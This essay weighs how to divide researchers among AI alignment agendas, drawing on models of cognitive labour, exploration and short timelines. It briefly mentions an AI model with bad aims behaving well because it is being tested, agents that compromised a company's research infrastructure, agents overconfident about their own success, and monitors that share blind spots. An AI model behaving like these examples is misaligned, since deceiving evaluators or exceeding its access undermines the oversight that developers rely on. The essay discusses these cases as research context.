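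Scientists may not need ambition to spread their effort across theories. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum post about Kitcher's paper, objects that scientists who care only about the truth would suspend judgement when two theories were nearly tied and explore both. That is plausible, but it is less clear why they would work on a theory that they all considered much weaker, and Kitcher thinks communities sometimes need people who do. His example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents.

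Kitcher's and Strevens's models also assume that every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and what each project's success function is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, used computer simulations to test what happens without that knowledge. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface on which distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists chose between two projects with the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist joined the project where their own contribution seemed likely to earn the most.

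When the scientists could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well between the two projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced how far each scientist could see, from a maximum of about 24 units. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, a severe misallocation. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few of the people on the easier project underestimates how many work on it, and so overestimates how much one more person would add.

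Mistakes about success functions did less damage. In another set of simulations, the scientists could all see each other but disagreed about how hard the projects were. Even when their estimates of the harder project's "easiness" were typically off by as much as the true value, only 7% of scientists ended up on the wrong project. The figure rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Most of these errors favoured the easier project, but with only 50 scientists they favoured the harder one.

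Muldoon and Weisberg accept that researchers in a very small field may know roughly what everyone else is doing. Alignment may be small enough for this, since reviewers have at least tried to list its agendas and count the people on them. The success functions are a harder problem. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's assumptions are either right or wrong, so a probability of 0.4 can only describe how people are willing to bet. Where all the concepts are new, people have little evidence for such bets, which makes any precise division, such as 16 and 4, hard to defend for alignment. There is still a case for hedging, since the same ignorance makes agendas hard to rank, and Muldoon and Weisberg themselves think hedging is often right.

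Credit can also go to the wrong people. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) simulated scientists who hear about discoveries through their social contacts. When two scientists make the same discovery at the same time, the better-connected one tends to get the credit. The community started with the best possible division, 70 scientists on one research programme and 30 on another. Newcomers then chose programmes partly by how often people from their own social group had received credit there, and the community quickly moved away from that division.

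Even well-informed competitors may choose projects that are too alike. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams each pick a project from a continuous range. The more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the teams choose projects that are more correlated than is best for society. If a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when that team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so the team has too little reason to bear the extra cost of an unusual project. They find the same bias in a simpler version where projects either succeed or fail and a team earns more by winning alone than by sharing the win.

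This is compatible with Kitcher's argument, because he compares prize-seekers with truth-seekers who all crowd onto the best method, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare competitors with an ideal planner. Competition could spread researchers more than the pure pursuit of truth would and still not spread them enough. Dasgupta and Maskin's result is a theorem about idealised teams, and they call their conclusion tentative. Still, it gives funders a reason to pay extra for projects that differ from everyone else's, which is what Krakovna and OpenAI recommend for alignment.

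None of these models explains where new options come from. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that inventing theories draws on the same pool of labour as developing old ones, so a community that puts everyone on existing theories will never have any others. In the worked example, some of the 20 researchers would have to leave the two existing agendas to look for a third, and the formula assigns their search no value until they find one.

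### When one success is not enough

So far we have assumed that agendas are substitutes, meaning that one success is enough and a second adds little. This assumption fits the search for a molecule's structure, which only has to be found once. But alignment agendas may be complements, meaning that each solves part of the problem and developers have to combine them. For example, a developer might need one method to give a model good aims and another to detect when the first has failed.

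If a developer needs both of two agendas to succeed, and they succeed independently, the chance of success is *p*₁ × *p*₂. This changes almost every lesson of the worked example. With *c* = 0.4 for both, putting all 20 researchers on one agenda gives no chance of success, and an even split gives about 6%. Ranking the agendas no longer affects how to divide the researchers. With *c* = 0.6 and 0.3, the best split is still 10 and 10, because the ceilings multiply the result by the same amount under every split. A shared assumption becomes an advantage. If both agendas depend on the same assumption, as in the table's fourth row, the chance that both succeed rises from 6% to 13%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

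Many safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a developer has two monitors, each of which misses one dangerous action in five, and neither is good enough alone. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one action in 25, but if they have the same blind spots, adding the second monitor achieves nothing. The developer needs several safeguards that fail in different ways.

The case for funding complementary agendas would hold even if alignment had a paradigm, because a developer who knew exactly which safeguards would work would still have to pay for all of them. It doesn't extend to incompatible agendas, since the safeguards have to work together in one system. RLHF and interpretability can complement each other in this way. Brain-like AGI safety and RLHF are closer to substitutes, because they mostly prepare for different kinds of AI.

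Funders can tell whether two agendas are alternatives or are both needed by asking whether success in one would make the other unnecessary. Otherwise, they may count three safeguards for the same kind of model as three chances of success, when the model's developer needs all three to work.

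## How long a research community should keep exploring

A research community that moves people around as results come in has to decide when it has seen enough to drop the alternatives.

The usual model of this decision is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Playing a machine that looks worse costs money on average, but the gambler can use what they learn on every later play. The value of exploring therefore depends on how many plays remain, called the horizon.

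Suppose a team has a method that succeeds half the time. A new method succeeds either 80% or 10% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. On average the new method succeeds 45% of the time, so a team with a single attempt left should stay with the old one.

With more attempts left, the team can try the new method once and then use whichever looks better. If the trial succeeds, the probability that the new method is the good kind rises from 1/2 to 8/9. Its expected success rate rises to about 72%, so the team switches. If the trial fails, the expected rate drops to about 23% and the team goes back to the old method. The trial succeeds 45% of the time, so the average success rate in each later round is

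0.45 × 0.722 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Over *T* rounds the team can expect 0.45 + 0.6(*T* − 1) successes if it tries the new method, and 0.5*T* if it never does. With one round left, exploring is worse, with 0.45 expected successes against 0.5. With two rounds it is slightly better, at 1.05 against 1, and with ten the difference grows to 5.85 against 5.

A long horizon can also justify giving a disappointing method a second trial. After one failure, another trial has only a 23% chance of success, and a success would bring the method's expected success rate back to just 55%. If the team then commits permanently to whichever method looks better, the second trial is worthwhile only if more than 25 rounds follow it. If the team keeps learning instead, it needs fewer rounds, but still far more than the single later round that justified the first trial.

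The horizon is measured in rounds rather than years. If a fair trial of an alignment agenda takes two years, a deadline four years away leaves two rounds. If a trial takes six months, the same deadline leaves eight. Faster trials therefore partly substitute for a later deadline.

The bandit problem also gives every round equal weight, which is right when each round is a patient. Alignment may be different, because a failed experiment on a harmless model wastes some effort, whereas the method a developer uses on the first dangerous system could matter enormously. If only the last round counts, exploring is worthwhile even with just one earlier trial, because it raises the final chance of success from 50% to 60%. But methods need developing as well as testing, and a team working on a rival method isn't improving the favourite.

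### Zollman's simulated scientists

When researchers share their results, each can learn from trials that others run. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe the resulting free-rider problem, in which the community needs someone to test the options that look worse, but individual scientists have too little incentive to do it.

Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, takes this to the extreme by assuming that scientists only test what they currently think is best. He gives the example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their degrees of belief that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it, and both get slightly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic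 researcher's belief has fallen to 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again or finds out that it was better. If she had seen only her own result, her belief would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round the scientists test the treatment they favour, look at their own results and those of their contacts, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so testing it teaches them nothing about the new one. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, because their beliefs can then no longer change, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new treatment is better.

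He compared three patterns of communication, with 10,000 runs for each group size. In a ring, each scientist hears only from two neighbours. In a wheel, every scientist is also linked to a central figure. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The new treatment was better in every run. Scientists in the ring reached that conclusion most often but most slowly, those in the complete network reached it least often but fastest, and those in the wheel were in between on both measures.

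A search through every possible network of up to six people confirmed the pattern. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have cut the group in two. The fastest networks had all or nearly all the possible links. After a disappointing set of results, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in a highly connected group as in a sparse one. When only one scientist was still testing the new treatment, the highly connected group was almost three times as likely as the sparse one to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse group, a run of bad luck discourages a few neighbours while others keep gathering evidence.

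Stubbornness can also keep a community from giving up on the better treatment too early. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a version of the model that Zollman published in 2010, in which a scientist's initial opinion of a treatment works like a memory of past trials. A scientist who remembers two successes and two failures, and then sees 8 successes in 12 new trials, raises the estimated success rate from 50% to 62.5%. One who remembers 200 of each raises it only to 50.5%. Zollman's scientists saw so much new data in each round that they had to be far more stubborn than this for it to affect the results. When they could remember up to 1,000 successes and up to 1,000 failures, the results were much the same as before. With a maximum of about 3,000 of each, the three networks were about equally reliable. The complete network became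 the most reliable only when opinions were stronger still, because it then no longer gave up on the better treatment too early.

A research community does badly when its scientists are stubborn and have few contacts, because each needs a great deal of evidence to change their mind and receives very little. Wu and O'Connor point out that such a group learns so slowly that it looks like one that will never agree. In Zollman's simulations, many such groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds, which he counted as failure.

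The community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to find the best one and then gives way to agreement. Advocates of delaying consensus in alignment can cite Zollman on the need to keep approaches diverse, but transient diversity also requires the field to converge eventually, and a deadline limits how long it can wait.

### Did this happen with stomach ulcers?

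Zollman's main historical example is research on peptic ulcers. In the usual account, acid and bacteria were rival explanations until 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause. Zollman argues that if fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, some researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

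In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and just one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By comparison, 145 contained "acid" or a word built on it. The search did not cover other languages, and the database may have missed some papers. Still, the result suggests that most researchers had abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything.

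They had other reasons to do so. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Many doctors thought stress was responsible. Treatments that reduced stomach acid also seemed to work. The most effective one until the late 1970s was an operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion.

Radomski and colleagues add that a study everyone reads has more readers who might find its mistakes. Two researchers had already warned about the stain, and Palmer cited them. The scientists in Zollman's model can outweigh a bad result with more data, but they can't examine how somebody obtained it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which widely sharing a misleading result led a whole field astray.

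The ulcer story is still a warning about exploiting too early, though for a different reason. Doctors had a treatment that visibly helped, so they had less reason to look for a better one. Making Palmer's paper harder to find would not have changed that.

### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage in reliability was below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time. The advantage was gone at 52.5%, where scientists in every kind of network nearly always found the better treatment.

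Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. If the group had to choose after 100 rounds, it would do better to share everything.

Isolation helped most when the two options were hard to tell apart, the community was small and each batch of data was small. Alignment may meet all these conditions. Many of its agendas have only a handful of researchers, and a single result is rarely strong evidence about which agenda is better. But isolation also deprives researchers of data when data are already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers keep testing both options, or require stronger evidence before giving up on one.

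A later model supports continued testing. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 12 scientists who each shared their data and opinions with all the others. Some scientists ignored their colleagues' opinions, while others averaged them with their own. If everyone tested only their current favourite, the groups that averaged were significantly less likely to find the better option, because everyone soon favoured the same one. But if each scientist tested the other option just 0.5% of the time, the two kinds of group did equally well.

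Justin and colleagues also tried making scientists wait before they switched options. With a ten-round delay, both kinds of group did better than with no delay, though groups whose members ignored one another's opinions still did better than the others. With a fifty-round delay, a group of ten found the better option in 95.7% of runs if its members ignored one another's opinions and in 93.1% if they averaged them.

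Researchers can agree on which agenda looks best without harming the search, as long as some of them keep working on the others. This weakens the argument for delaying consensus. Disagreement is useful in Zollman's model because the scientists in it never test an option they think is worse. A funder can get the same benefit by paying people to test those options, without encouraging anyone to be stubborn.

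### What a community could do in practice

Wu and O'Connor review how models produce transient diversity and ask which of these methods should be used in practice. They reject a general limit on communication because it slows learning and goes against the norm that scientists share their findings. Small amounts of stubbornness or confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's existing opinion, can help. But people can't easily adjust these traits, and larger amounts can split a community into camps that never agree. Diversity can also arise when powerful scientists ignore what marginalised colleagues report, since the powerful then learn more slowly and keep exploring, but nobody should promote this.

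They make an exception for short periods of isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, had four teams work separately on the same data with different methods and compare their images only at the end. Because the teams had not influenced one another, the similarity of their images was better evidence that the picture was right. The teams shared a goal and differed only in their methods, so the case supports independent checks within an agenda more than it supports rival agendas.

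Wu and O'Connor's most practical suggestion is that funders coordinate the exploration by giving most of the money to the approaches that look best and a smaller amount to the rest. This resembles a common solution to the bandit problem, in which the gambler usually plays the machine with the best record but occasionally tries another, and does so less often as time passes. Researchers need not switch back and forth, because a few laboratories can work permanently on the less promising options. Those laboratories may need long grants, and the people in them may deserve some compensation for taking a career risk on the community's behalf.

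Funders have to know which approaches look best, but scientists often disagree. When they do, Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting the clearly weak proposals and holding a lottery among the rest, possibly with better odds for the favourites. They think a lottery makes most sense when accuracy matters more than speed, so a close deadline weakens the case for using one.

Funders also have limited influence where companies do most of the research, as in the United States, where business performs about 75% of research and development. A company that reads everyone else's findings but keeps its own secret can benefit from transient diversity while leaving others worse off. In one model that Wu and O'Connor describe, the secretive group learned from outsiders' trials, while the outsiders had less evidence and so spent longer exploring poor options. Wu and O'Connor would require companies to share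 their findings, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to pay for research.

Finally, they propose bringing in researchers from a wider range of backgrounds and making sure that others listen to them. These researchers may test different things and may think of options nobody had considered.

### Followers and mavericks

A bandit problem starts with a fixed list of options, whereas researchers often have to find the options first. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, picture this as a search across a landscape. Each point is a way of studying a topic, including the question, the instruments, the methods of analysis and the background theory. The height of a point represents how important a scientist's discoveries there would be. Their landscape was a grid of 10,201 points, mostly flat, with two smooth hills.

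Scientists start at random points on the flat ground and can see only the points next to them. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three strategies. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find a slope. "Followers" prefer neighbouring points that someone has already visited, if those points are higher than their own. "Mavericks" prefer points that nobody has visited, and they back up and change direction if the ground falls.

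| Strategy | How often 10 scientists found both peaks | Average time when they did | Share of the hills that 400 scientists explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 rounds | 24% after 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | – | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 rounds | 90% after 200 rounds |

Followers did badly because they circled their own or one another's trails, and most of those who started far from a hill never reached one. Even groups of 200 followers found both peaks only 12% of the time. So learning from others can be worse than ignoring them if people use what they learn to copy.

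Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the strategies. A group of 100 followers explored 7% of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 15%. With 400 followers, ten mavericks raised it from 17% to 28%. Because the gain was larger in the larger group, they concluded that mavericks also stimulate followers by opening paths for them. Their own figures make this doubtful, since ten mavericks with no followers explored about 12% of the hills in the same time, more than they added to either group.

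Groups of only mavericks did best in the simulations, so the results don't support a mixed community either. Weisberg and Muldoon get to a mixture by assuming, outside the model, that mavericks need more resources because they can't borrow as much equipment, technique and background work from others. This is plausible, but the best proportion of mavericks then depends on how much more they need, which nobody has measured.

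Several philosophers have criticised the model. In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander and colleagues argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also said that Weisberg and Muldoon's case for dividing labour rested on errors, and warned against expecting much from social learning on complicated landscapes. In the same year Johanna Thoma attributed the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In her alternative model, dividing scientists into explorers and people who build on others' work helps, provided that scientists are not too inflexible or too ignorant of what others are doing. Samuli Pöyhönen found in 2017 that a mixture of strategies helps only if the problem is hard enough. Rosenstock and colleagues found something similar for communication.

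A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to explore, but on a more rugged one, a scientist who reaches the top of a small hill may have to go down before finding a higher one. Wu and O'Connor think such problems justify much more exploration than bandit problems do. In a bandit problem, people test an option that looks worse in case it is better, whereas on a rugged landscape it can make sense to pursue an option that really is worse, because it may lead to something better. A short horizon is especially damaging here, since explorers may run out of time while they are still going down.

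### When researchers judge by different standards

All the models so far assume that scientists judge the same result in the same way, which is a poor description of a preparadigmatic field. Michelini and Osorio (2025) drop this assumption in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* In their basic model, 30 scientists search a rugged landscape of approaches. Each approach consists of ten choices, and the value of each choice depends on five of the others. The scientists may score the same approach differently. They improve their approaches one choice at a time and adopt a colleague's approach if they score it above their own.

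When all the scientists had the same standards, the results resembled Zollman's: groups that communicated sparsely were slower but did better in the end. When standards differed, groups did best if everyone heard from everyone and reported everything they had tried, including what they had rejected. An approach that one scientist considered useless was sometimes what another needed, and if scientists reported only their favourites, the other never heard about it.

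Groups with differing standards could even outperform groups with shared standards. In the basic set-up, this happened once scientists were liable to disagree about roughly 30% of the elements they were scoring. At that level of disagreement, they did better than groups with shared standards when there were up to ten opinions on each disputed element, but worse when there were at most two.

Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied each scientist is with their own approach, so their result is less encouraging for a field as divided as alignment than it looks. By that measure, thirty scientists succeed even if each is satisfied with a different approach. This is reasonable for, say, climate scientists who need models for different purposes. But a developer who has to make one system safe needs an approach that works, not just one that satisfies its proponents by their own standards.

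The advice about sharing is more convincing. Alignment researchers could publish the ideas they tried and dropped, in enough detail for someone who sees the problem differently to use them. This would cost little compared with funding another agenda, and it would make researchers with different agendas more likely to borrow from each other, which helped nineteenth-century chemists.

### How well alignment fits these models

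Scientists in Zollman's model can get misleading results by chance, but their results are right on average, so a large group nearly always finds the better treatment. If a test misleads everyone in the same direction, a larger group only becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Alignment researchers have two reasons to worry about this. A method may pass every test on today's models and fail on a later kind of AI. A capable model with bad aims may also behave well because it is being tested, so a bad method and a good one can produce the same test results.

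Suppose the new method in the example from the start of this section still succeeds either 80% or 10% of the time, but the team sees only the result of a test. The team again tries the new method once and then uses whichever method looks better. A good method passes the test 80% of the time. If a bad one passes 10% of the time, exploring is worthwhile with two or more rounds left. If a bad one passes 50% of the time, the team needs at least four rounds. If a bad one passes 60% of the time or more, a single trial is never worthwhile, however many rounds are left, because one pass does not raise the new method's expected success rate above the old one's. The team would need at least two passes before it had reason to switch, which uses up more rounds. If bad methods pass as often as good ones, no amount of testing helps. A funder with little time may therefore gain more from a better test than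 from another agenda evaluated with the existing test.

Agendas also differ in the quality of their feedback. Researchers working on iterative alignment quickly learn whether a change improves a current model's behaviour, but not whether it will work on a much more capable one. Interpretability researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and check whether their tools find it, which gives reliable feedback about planted goals but weaker evidence about goals that arise on their own. In agent foundations, researchers can be certain that a proof is correct without knowing whether its definitions fit any real AI. Researchers studying brain-like AGI cannot yet test their ideas on the kind of system they have in mind.

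A community that moves people towards whatever is showing results will favour agendas with quick feedback, whether or not they are the most likely to produce methods that work on dangerous systems. Ulcer researchers did something similar when they concentrated on acid, because treatments that reduced it brought visible relief. Slower agendas may need protection for longer than their record alone would justify, but funders then have little evidence for deciding how long.

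The models are also unrealistic about the list of options. One of Zollman's two treatments is always better, and Weisberg and Muldoon's peaks are on the map from the start. If no current alignment agenda would work on the systems that matter, pursuing them all for longer only gives the field more time to compare agendas that would fail. A bandit problem, like Kitcher's model, leaves out the search for new options.

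The right answer may also be a combination. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that does worse than its rival, so doctors gradually stop prescribing and studying it. The drug would have been highly effective alongside a third treatment, but doctors could never discover this by testing each drug on its own. Alignment researchers who drop an agenda because it fails by itself could make the same mistake, particularly if a safe system needs several methods together.

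## The case for concentrating when time is short

Suppose an agenda needs twenty years of work before anyone can use its results, and there is a 5% chance that dangerous AI is more than twenty years away. The agenda's expected value is then a twentieth of what it would be with unlimited time. An agenda that needs two years loses much less, so people with short timelines may prefer it even if they think the slow one understands the problem better. This loss from late results is separate from the effect in the bandit problem, where a short horizon makes it less worthwhile to find out which option is best.

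*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point about AI safety work in general. If AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, detailed plans that use ready-made techniques look most valuable, and slow strategies such as outreach to high-school students lose much of their value.

Slow agendas also take researchers away from other work. Charbel-Raphaël makes this argument in a comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a forum post that defends slow agendas. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, every hour spent on deep theory could have gone to aligning and monitoring current language models, to interpretability or to government policy. How much is lost depends on who is doing the theory. A new recruit could learn either kind of work, but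 a mathematician who has spent ten years on agent foundations might add little to a team that trains language models. The argument is therefore stronger for new funding and new people than for established specialists.

Another reason to concentrate is that, in Kitcher's S-shaped model, an agenda achieves little until it has enough people. A field can often grow until several agendas reach that size, but there may not be time for this before 2027. Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money if time is that short, because projects take time to start and newcomers take time to train. Splitting a fixed pool of experts could then leave every team too small. Computing power can be scarce in the same way for agendas that train large models. But the argument is weak against an agenda that two people can pursue with pen and paper.

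Finally, developers may be unable to adopt many methods at once. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter on Nesov's post, thinks AI companies are unlikely to pursue a research direction that their leaders do not respect. Even changes the leaders want can be disruptive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how, in July, the company shut down a service it used for training after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Teams had to rework how they ran experiments, and for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. When changes are this disruptive, a developer in a hurry is unlikely to try ten new alignment methods. This is a good reason to choose a few methods by the deadline, but a weaker reason to have only a few to choose from, since an organisation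 can develop several in parallel and pick one later.

### Leaving unfinished agendas to AI researchers

Nesov accepts that some agendas have no hope of becoming practical for decades if humans do all the work. He still thinks people should pursue them, because AI systems may soon take over much of alignment research, and people could use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda as a prompt to direct that work. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which research to do.

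The argument does not depend on long timelines being likely. It applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, since Nesov thinks interpretability and AI control may well be useful soon anyway. He expects AIs to make better progress on an agenda if people already understand it well, so partial progress in the last years, or even months, before AI takes over the research could be important.

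*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post, describes two models of how much early human work matters. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and human and AI contributions add up. If humans contribute 10 units and AIs later contribute 1,000, doubling the human part raises the total by about 1%. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge the AIs' research, so the output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI labour, and doubling the understanding doubles the output. Nesov's argument is much stronger if the multiplicative model is closer to the truth.

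A reply to the post accepts that supervision will be the bottleneck but argues for working on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. Someone who wants AIs to solve a particular problem could instead study that problem now, in order to supervise them better. The reply favours oversight because it would let people safely use more powerful models and would help with everyone's problems at once.

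This may be the best argument for concentration, because people can accept it without thinking the slow agendas are worthless. If AIs will do most of the work on every agenda, the most urgent task is to make their work trustworthy. The original post's author objects that oversight researchers can't scientifically measure whether one deployment is as safe as another without the missing theory. The reply suggests asking instead whether a company's safety team is equally worried by both deployments. That standard is easier to apply, but a safety team can be wrong.

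Oversight also matters because relying on AIs could make different agendas fail together. Starting from different assumptions would normally give the agendas some protection against this, but if AIs finish all of them, they all depend on the AIs working honestly and competently. One commenter on Nesov's post thinks the AIs won't, because the AI that people want as a research assistant will itself be misaligned. If so, the agendas fail together, and having many of them helps much less than it seems to.

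Charbel-Raphaël replies to Nesov that short timelines reduce the usefulness of slow research "by probably a factor of 10". He agrees that a future AI researcher would probably be better off with a half-finished paper on decision theory than with nothing. But he doubts that current work in agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, handing it to AIs could entrench bad ideas. He would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methodology or how to verify results. He also suspects that theorists find Nesov's argument convincing partly because it implies they should carry on with what they are doing.

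Charbel-Raphaël does not say how he arrived at a factor of ten, and even if he is right, a tenfold cut need not leave an agenda with no researchers. Suppose both agendas follow the success curve from the example with twenty researchers, with a ceiling of 0.4 for the favoured agenda and 0.04 for the slow one. If they succeed or fail independently, the slow agenda should get its first researcher once the favoured one has 28. Iterative alignment alone already has far more people than that. Real agendas may respond to effort differently, though, and one that needs a critical mass would gain nothing from a single researcher.

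### Who would decide what the AI researchers work on

Jurkovic agrees that an AI workforce could take up slow agendas but thinks this changes what humans should do now. Companies will direct most of that workforce, so an agenda needs credibility and a widely accepted account of how it would help. Without these, he warns, work on the agenda will likely be wasted. He allows that the AIs might recognize an unpopular agenda's value and persuade the company's leaders, or that they might be free to choose their own research.

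He also advises people to prepare to supervise AI researchers, since companies may want human experts for this and will prefer those with recognisable credentials or good relations with the company. He would postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

John Wentworth replied that lab leaders would hardly matter, because no company has much of a lead and none keeps its best models private for long. As long as one leading company keeps selling access, outsiders can use nearly the best models on whatever they like. He thought the important thing was to learn how to use AI researchers well.

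Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies still have far more compute. Once AI can automate research, he expects them to devote much more of it to their own projects than to paying customers, leaving outside efforts unable to keep up. Wentworth replied that several companies have plenty of compute and that it usually makes economic sense for developers to sell their models to specialists in using them. He also doubted that compute would limit alignment research at all. Teixeira also worried that finishing an agenda sooner wouldn't help if dangerous AI arrived sooner as well.

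Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why the public might lose access to AI models. A company might withdraw a model that was too useful for cyberattacks, or sell it only to large, vetted customers. If AI speeds up progress enough, a company with a lead of just 90 days could also have a far more capable model than anyone else. Ruthenis hoped that some organisation would arrange early access for a varied group of trusted alignment researchers.

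By late 2026, Wentworth was largely right about access. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the research skills of 20 models, including leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, without working at either company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of $282 per attempt at a task. But users don't have complete control, since Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model refused one of the eight tasks.

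Ruthenis's concern also has some support. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities, though outsiders were testing GPT-6 Astra by October. That month, OpenAI also released mathematical results from an internal model, so the public does not have access to everything the company has.

Teixeira's case looks strongest on compute. OpenAI published a second account of its research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, which few independent researchers could afford, and it excludes the cost of the experiments the agents run. Someone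 proving theorems about idealised agents may need little compute, but an independent researcher who has to train many large models would struggle to compete.

Some evidence also supports Teixeira's point about speed. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic kept many of the most useful details out of the published assessment. If METR is right, though, the AI labour that might help a slow agenda finish in time is also reducing the time available.

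### What AI could contribute to research by late 2026

When Nesov wrote in April 2025, his argument depended mostly on what future AI might do. OpenAI's November report gives some idea of what AI can do now. The Rundown AI reports that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The results also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate at checking training runs, but a 75% failure rate at complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

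An unfinished agenda is much less well defined than a four-hour task. OpenAI's September account suggests that its agents mostly work on problems people have chosen for them. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said OpenAI's Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

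TasteVal examines one part of research judgment more closely. A model receives a machine-learning problem, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same limits. If the best expert on a task needs 20 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the model counts as twice as efficient.

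On this measure Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have kept doubling only about every fifteen months.

These results are encouraging for hand-offs with a clear problem and a reliable score, and the tasks include making models resist adversarial prompts. But most of agent foundations has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small for either drop to be statistically significant. Unlike the best humans, the models also seldom repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

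TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *rTaste* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer, in which agents read a paper and then choose what to test. *rTaste* also cites evidence that agents are overconfident about their success on coding tasks. Such overconfidence would be a serious weakness in an alignment researcher, because outside checks on alignment work are often poor.

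Originality is harder still to test. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 official model submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a component's structure. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not require it.

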